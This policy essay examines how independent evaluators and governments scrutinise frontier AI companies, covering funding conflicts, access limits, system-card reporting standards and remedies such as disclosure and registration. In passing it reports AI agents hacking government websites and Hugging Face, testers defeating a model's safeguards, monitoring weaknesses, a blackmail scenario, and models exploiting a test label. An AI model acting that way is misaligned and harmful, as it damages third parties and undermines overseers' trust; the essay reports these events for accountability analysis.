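Conrad Stosz, former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), objects that companies are choosing their own evaluators and audit terms instead of asking for more government oversight. He is now head of governance at Transluce, according to the Los Angeles Times. His career gives him reasons to favour both government testing and private evaluators, but his objection doesn't depend on those reasons, because a company that can choose among evaluators can avoid the ones it expects to be difficult.

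The objection is too broad as a description of what companies ask for. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Google released a policy framework in June 2026 calling for government-overseen audits of the most advanced models. OpenAI has asked Congress to give CAISI a central role, and Amodei wants the government to have the power to block models. Stosz's case is stronger on what companies do while outside scrutiny is voluntary. Anthropic declined to submit a model to the British institute in the same month that it promised METR deep access.

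The evaluators mostly replied by proposing conditions for working inside the companies. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Stosz said many evaluators wanted to be embedded, but he asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, which he chairs, is drafting best practices. These measures could make evaluators harder to control, but companies would still choose who evaluates them.

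American government testing began with voluntary agreements that CAISI's predecessor signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. In November 2024 the office published its first evaluation, in which it and the British institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90 percent of the easiest hacking tasks and 36 percent of those at the next level. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. A government tester could therefore publish unflattering results about a company's product even though its access was voluntary. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that the office still relied on voluntary agreements and focused largely on national security. She also argued that a review with no consequences for the company is not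 meaningful oversight.

In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the general public yet, and Altman told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Hashim called this a licensing regime, though one without defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. The administration had shown that it could hold back a model, but outsiders had no published test for judging the decision.

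The European Union has clearer legal powers. Unlike METR, the European Commission doesn't need a developer's invitation to evaluate a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear how far the Commission could look into internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

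The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, relies on promises, and Trump has called it "morally binding". The one-page document includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not explain how evaluators should work. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

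ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already presented its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. Such company-controlled scrutiny could displace a stronger kind, because OpenAI will have little reason to offer more if officials accept narrow, temporary assessments as an audit. The assessments could still give officials a useful start if they insist on a broader audit.

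### METR's money

METR's independence matters a great deal because it has the best access of any outside evaluator. In September 2026, just after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that METR had a hidden financial link to Anthropic. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos reported that his post had drawn nearly 5 million views, but did not check whether the allegation was true. Bass claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz holds Anthropic shares that help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. He also claimed that these organisations support METR, and that METR gives Anthropic favourable reviews that raise the value of the shares.

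Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company. That would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a co-founder of Anthropic.

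The payments to METR are the least supported part of Bass's allegation. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but the accounts of the allegation do not show how much of this, if any, came from people or foundations that own Anthropic shares. Protos doubled the figure to $142 million a year, which assumes that METR will raise as much again in the next six months. METR does have an older connection to one of these funders, Coefficient Giving. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center in 2022.

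METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company, and that it seeks a broad, independent set of funders. But it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. METR uses this support for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. This link to the companies is direct and documented, unlike the one Bass alleged. If a company withdrew its support, it would end an evaluation and also make METR's other work more expensive.

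METR's record does not fit the charge of favourable reviews very well. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that AI doing its own research posed little risk, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. These findings count against the claim that METR protects Anthropic, but they do not prove its independence, because an evaluator could publish such criticism and still go easy on a more damaging subject.

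*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, objects to the political views of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with RAND. Neither objection would show that a METR test was wrong. The article also objects that investors in AI companies fund the organisations that assess those companies, which is a fair concern if the amounts are large. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing the names of its major donors, the size of their gifts and any holdings they have in AI companies. Anthropic already requires that its evaluators own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially, and it could extend that rule to the evaluators' largest funders.

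### What outsiders found

In September 2026 Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. This is strong evidence that companies don't fully control which bad news about them becomes public. Transluce had tested systems for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it had something to lose by embarrassing one of them. OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor two months later, which suggests that the disclosure didn't end the relationship. But Transluce's new task is to review OpenAI's tests, not to look for more incidents, and Mowshowitz reports that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

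The disclosure also shows the limits of company reporting. Readers could have taken OpenAI's earlier admission of the attack on Hugging Face as a full account of what its agents had done. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. He has not yet proved this, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no evaluator's contract covers.

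METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides evidence for both hypotheses. OpenAI invited the two groups in, and they noticed that data were missing from what it gave them. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three trips, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. If they hadn't persisted, they might have published a confident report based on incomplete records.

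They also described how dependence on the company affected their writing. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They added that in some decisions they had considered the risk that developers would stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This is the most direct evidence that control over access can soften outside scrutiny, even without threats, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access involves a trade-off.

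Outsiders do seem to check the arguments that companies publish. Between March and early November 2026, METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which it could not have written if Anthropic had published nothing. But this meant that Anthropic chose the subjects. Anthropic's February report also relied on internal tests and a staff survey that readers could not see, and METR did not judge whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

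Publishing a test also opens its method to criticism. The British institute's criticism of research on AI scheming gave Sacks grounds to call such tests "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's blackmail study, openly described how his team built the scenario. If the model tried to email the chief executive for help, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane. Critics could make a specific objection to the study because its designers had explained what they did, while a company that kept the same test private would have faced no criticism.

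Evaluators are also reaching lawmakers directly. Chris Painter, METR's president, and Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, submitted testimony to the Senate on September 30, 2026. Painter's covered the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns in the behaviour of AI agents. In the espionage case a year earlier, the House committee had relied almost entirely on Anthropic's account. Congress now has better sources on incidents, at least when evaluators have seen the records.

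Hiring by AI companies may weaken the capacity for outside scrutiny even as access improves. Hatheway wrote that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that researchers who stay at universities rely on corporate partnerships for computing power. Hashim listed several independent experts who had recently joined AI companies. Three economists went to the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, two philosophers went to Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had written on how to regulate AI developers, went to OpenAI. Hashim put the median salary of American professors in philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and wrote that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

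Ball argued that the most important decisions happen inside the companies, where outsiders can't see them. People who join a company may learn more and improve those decisions, but they also leave the group that could have examined it without its permission. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend it.

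## Judging a company's claims and limiting its conflict of interest

A legislator's aide without technical training may have only a few days to decide whether a company's finding should change a bill. She can't rerun the test, and many people who could rerun it work for developers. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought a layperson in this position can sometimes have good reason to trust one expert over another. In *Experts* (2001), he examined five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

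### Five ways to judge an expert

An aide without technical training can check part of an expert's argument. She can't tell whether an attack would work against a well-defended browser, but she can see whether the company reported a false-positive rate. Alvin Goldman adds that a layperson can learn from how a debate goes, since an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. Anthropic did fairly well by this measure after announcing Mythos, because it later published false-positive figures that Khlaaf had said were missing. But a critic who can't see a company's logs may be unable to rebut its account of an incident, even if the account is wrong. A well-coached witness can also sound better informed than she is, so fluency is a poor guide.

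Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence if they all got their opinion from the same source. Alvin Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than he does alone. In AI, several experts may agree because they have all read the same system card. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that developers report most scores for the newest models, and that independent checks arrive weeks to months later.

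Academic critics may also be describing older technology. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that in 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the most capable model tested was GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, or an older one. That share was about 5 percent, down from 9 percent in 2025. An aide should check which model a critic tested before counting the criticism against a new one.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that an opinion that depends on another expert's is always worthless. He seems right in at least some cases. A scientist who repeats a colleague's view may trust that colleague because his earlier results held up, in which case her trust is some evidence that he is reliable.

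Credentials show that established specialists judged someone competent, so they are most useful in fields with settled methods. AI testing has few such methods, and Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A doctorate in machine learning is also weak evidence that its holder can predict what a terrorist would do with a model.

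Interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to discover. Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, an early example of the funding effect. In it, 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. He concludes that a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who isn't clearly biased over a rival who is. Such a clear contrast is rare in AI policy, where Amodei, LeCun, Huang and Sacks have all had money or a career at stake. A whole field can also exaggerate its results to attract funding, so independent safety researchers may be biased too.

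Alvin Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others don't. Some AI forecasts can also be checked this way, including the forecast of software engineering scores that Meserole cited to Congress.

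Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score. Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons covered the next two to three years. That period has passed, but the warning applied only if developers did not add safeguards, and they added some. A run of good outcomes can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If every launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed 39 percent of the time.

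*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that methods like these reliably lead a layperson to a better-justified judgment. This doubt is reasonable for predictions of catastrophe but less persuasive for narrower claims, such as whether a software flaw exists, because the software's maintainers can confirm or reject a reported flaw within weeks. An aide could make more claims checkable by asking every witness for a dated forecast of an outcome that a layperson could observe.

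### How far a warning should change a legislator's mind

Once an aide has some idea how often a source raises false alarms, she can work out how much a warning should change her mind. As an invented example, suppose she thinks a danger has a 20 percent chance of being real. The company would warn of it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because warnings also help its lobbying.

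In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 200, and the company would warn about 180 of them. It would also warn in 480 of the other 800 cases. Only 180 of its 660 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the aide's estimate from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

An independent test might detect 90 percent of real dangers and raise a false alarm in only 10 percent of other cases. It would then raise 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so an alarm from the test alone would raise the estimated chance of a real danger to about 69 percent. If the test's errors were independent of the company's, the test would confirm 90 percent of the company's 180 correct warnings and 10 percent of its 480 false ones, or 162 and 48. Warnings from both would therefore raise the estimate to about 77 percent.

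Independence here means that the company's false alarms don't make the tester's false alarms more likely, and that the same holds for the dangers they miss. A tester who borrows the company's questions, or depends on its money, may not meet this condition:

| Relation between the tester and the company | Real dangers on which both warn | False dangers on which both warn | Chance that the danger is real |
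|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 162 | 48 | 77% |
| The tester is as accurate as before, but warns only in cases where the company also warns | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| A shared method leads the tester to repeat 40% of the company's false alarms | 162 | 192 | 46% |
| The tester always repeats the company's result | 180 | 480 | 27% |

If the tester warns only when the company does, the company's warning adds nothing to the tester's 69 percent. A tester that always repeats the company's result adds no evidence to it. Alvin Goldman proved more generally that a second expert adds no evidence if she is as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true.

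Shared funding would have a similar effect if a tester were reluctant to contradict the company that paid it. The size of the effect depends on how often testers are reluctant, which the aide can't learn from the payment alone. Shared methods are easier to spot. Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos's hacking abilities drew heavily on tests that Anthropic had created or supported, so it was partly independent.

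The direction of a company's bias matters too. The company in this example would stay silent on only 20 of the 200 real dangers and 320 of the 800 false ones, so its silence should lower the aide's estimate from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Suppose another company prefers to hide bad news, and warns about 30 percent of real dangers and 5 percent of false ones. Its warning should raise the estimate to 60 percent, but its silence should lower it only to about 16 percent. The same developer might behave like the first company when it wants a law passed and like the second when it wants to launch a product.

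### What a checkable report contains

An aide can't estimate how often a test gives false alarms unless the company explains how it ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of 28 things a developer should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

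Under the checklist, a report should first explain which danger the test is relevant to, state what result would cause concern or rule it out, and give a sample question. It should also give the number of questions and explain how the testers graded the answers. Finally, it should identify the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, and the techniques the testers used to get the model to do its best. A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability, because it refused to answer, or because the testers didn't try very hard.

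The remaining items concern the results. A score should come with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison, usually with human experts. The company should state its conclusion, what result would have shown that conclusion to be wrong, and whether anyone involved disagreed. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, which can then confirm in the report that it has seen the detail.

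*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 items compared. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what would show the conclusions to be wrong. The best-documented test in Google's report met 5 of 19 applicable items, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI's and 11 of 23 for Anthropic's. The three authors had helped write STREAM, and their scores involved judgment, but they let the companies respond before finalizing the scores.

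Their best example shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of virology skills, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the test, required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the easier version had apparently hidden an improvement.

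STREAM covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company can also document a bad test perfectly. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Later guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, extends reporting expectations to outside evaluators. It recommends that they disclose as much as possible and enable others to repeat their work where feasible.

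### One system card, item by item

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because the company had to choose between two levels of biological danger. The High level concerns a novice who wants to use a known pathogen, and the Critical level concerns an expert developing a new one. According to *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical.

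One of the tests, TroubleshootingBench, measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An aide could go through the main STREAM items for it as follows:

| What a report should give | What OpenAI gives in its description of the test | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant danger | Hands-on knowledge that helps someone fix failed laboratory work | Yes |
| A result that would cause concern | A score above 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among experts | Yes |
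| A sample question and answer | An example of an error, but no complete question | Partly |
| Number and type of questions | 156 short-answer questions about 52 procedures | Yes |
| Quality checks | Scientists wrote the questions and independent experts reviewed them | Yes |
| How the answers were graded | No explanation of who or what graded them | Not here |
| The effect of refusals | A second score that counts refusals as correct | Yes |
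| Scores | 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct | Yes |
| Uncertainty | No margin of error in the written result | Not here |
| A human comparison | 12 independent experts with PhDs | Partly |
| An interpretation | Astra is above the threshold, and the test may be close to its limit | Yes |

Information marked "Not here" could still be elsewhere in the card, because a developer may explain its methods once for all its tests. These judgments are also rougher than a full STREAM assessment, which uses a detailed scoring guide.

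The aide can estimate part of the margin of error herself. If the 156 questions were independent, chance alone would give the score of 48 percent a margin of about 8 points either way, and the whole range would be above the threshold. But each procedure has three questions, and one error about a procedure may make a model get all three wrong. In the worst case, the test provides only 52 independent results. The margin would then be about 14 points, and the lower end of the range would fall just below the threshold. Counting refusals as correct removes this doubt, so OpenAI's conclusion looks sound.

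The treatment of refusals made more difference in another test, which has 60 questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Astra scored 63 percent, below the threshold of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals and partial, deliberately safe answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. If those responses are left out, as SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests, the score is about 86 percent. A reader who saw only the lowest figure would underestimate what the model knows, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing more than one.

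The decision not to rate the model Critical is harder to check. OpenAI introduced three new tests that use unpublished laboratory data, and Astra scored below the threshold on all three. On one, predicting how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds were hard to set and that it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The aide should ask how widely the experts' answers varied and whether OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw Astra's scores.

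OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in an older test that it is retiring. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions inferred that only one would, because the label of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". Astra scored zero on this test, while its predecessor scored 7.6 percent. When a generally more capable model scores lower than an older one, the test may be flawed.

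In an outside check, SecureBio found that Astra scored 57.8 percent on its virology test, the highest score it had seen. This supports the High rating but doesn't settle whether the model is Critical. The card presents OpenAI's summary of the finding, so the aide could ask SecureBio for its own account. She should also check the date of her copy of the card, because OpenAI corrected some health scores on September 22, nearly three weeks after publishing it.

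### Remedies and what they cost

Better reports help readers to find errors, but the company still has a stake in the result. Six remedies deal with different parts of that problem:

| Remedy | What it could fix | What it would leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of pay and shares | Hidden stakes | The stakes themselves | Loss of privacy |
| Recusal | Decisions by people with a stake | Their influence as witnesses | Loss of expertise |
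| Study registration | Buried results and changed methods | Anything the company did before registering | Delay |
| Access for replication | Mistakes in tests and analysis | Gaps in the data the company supplies | Security risks and staff time |
| Independent funding | An evaluator's need to please a client | Its need for access | A levy or public money |
| Government expertise | Reliance on the company's interpretation | Political pressure | Salaries and computing power |

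Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and medicine has used it the longest. Many medical journals use a standard form on which authors list relevant payments, shares and other ties from the past 36 months. Congress could ask the same of company witnesses, who don't currently have to disclose their pay or shares.

Journals mostly rely on authors to be honest, so the United States added a check. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database. In 2018, José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of a leading cancer hospital, days after reporters from the New York Times and ProPublica found that he had received millions of dollars from companies and failed to disclose it in dozens of articles.

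A similar register for AI could have revealed the undisclosed affiliations in the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy, if it covered shares and company positions as well as payments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found signs of much wider gaps in disclosure. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who received its awards or fellowships, but a search found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged the company's funding. The comparison is rough because it compares people with publications, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Some authors disclosed industry funding but declared no competing interests, which is a clearer failure.

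Even accurate disclosure does little if nobody uses it. In a national survey published in 2017, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that only about 5 percent of Americans knew whether their own doctor had received industry payments, although this information was in a public database. Legislative staff might look more carefully than patients, but they would still have to decide how much to discount what a witness told them.

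Disclosure can also make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate, so their estimates were worse.

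Witnesses should still disclose their stakes. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure can improve advice when advisers can avoid the conflict, because some then do. An AI company's employees can't easily avoid the conflict if much of their pay comes in shares. A committee that learns of a large stake should therefore act on it, for example by hearing from an outsider who has examined the same records.

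Recusal is stricter because it keeps people with a stake out of the decision. A company scientist could testify about a test but not sit on the panel that sets the standard for passing it. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty applies a related idea to whole governments, requiring them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. The article's guidelines advise officials to deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so in public whenever possible. Countries have applied the article unevenly, and the United States has not ratified the treaty.

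Copying the tobacco rule in full would be a mistake, because governments need to hear quickly from developers about security breaches and AI has benefits that cigarettes lack. The rule's duty of openness would suit AI much better. Anthropic briefed US officials privately on its biology results in 2023, and a public record of who attended and what the company asked for would have helped outsiders judge its influence.

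Under study registration, a company would file its research question and methods with an outside body before seeing the results. Leading medical journals have required this for clinical trials since 2005. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that among large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute, 17 of 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when registration was normal. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing whichever outcome looked best, though better standard treatment could also have made new benefits harder to find.

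Meta's studies of the 2020 election show how a company can weaken registration. The studies, conducted jointly with academics, were registered in advance, but one listed about three dozen departures from its plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content and did not disclose them when the research came out. They compare this to putting air filters on factories only while someone measures the pollution. Companies can also look at their data privately before deciding whether to register a study.

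Registering studies in advance would also be difficult for AI developers because they discover some of their most important findings by accident. Registration would suit routine pre-release tests much better. It need not reveal dangerous details, since a company can publish a digital fingerprint of a secret plan, as Anthropic did with its Mythos reports, and let an outside body compare the plan with the results later.

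Outsiders need a company's complete data to repeat its analysis. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for data. They published several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There is no sign that Facebook did this deliberately. METR and Redwood found a similar gap in OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack, but did so before publishing. Access agreements should therefore let researchers check a sample of the data they receive against the original records. This would take up staff time at the company and increase the risk of leaks.

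Embedded evaluators and other outside testers may rely on developers for money as well as access. Independent funding would help to reduce that reliance. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No single company could then punish a critical evaluator by withdrawing its payments. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so the fund would give evaluators less protection when their results embarrass all of the companies, such as a finding that every leading model can evade its monitors.

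The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This seems the better design if companies don't control the clearinghouse, since it could assign evaluators as well as pay them. It would still need a law or a contract to get evaluators inside the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people. This would be a particular danger if officials treated accreditation as proof that a model was safe.

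Governments could also employ more people who can judge the results themselves. Governments already share some expertise with each other. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), an international network of government AI institutes issued guidance in July 2026 on automated tests, in which a language model often grades the answers. Government testers have conflicts of interest too. Ministers may want a national company to succeed or a company they dislike to fail, and AI companies can offer the best testers far more money.

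A legislature also needs its own technical experts, because an executive agency may not share everything it knows. Congress once had about 140 in its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members of both parties on scientific questions. The office cost a little over $20 million a year when Congress stopped funding it in 1995.
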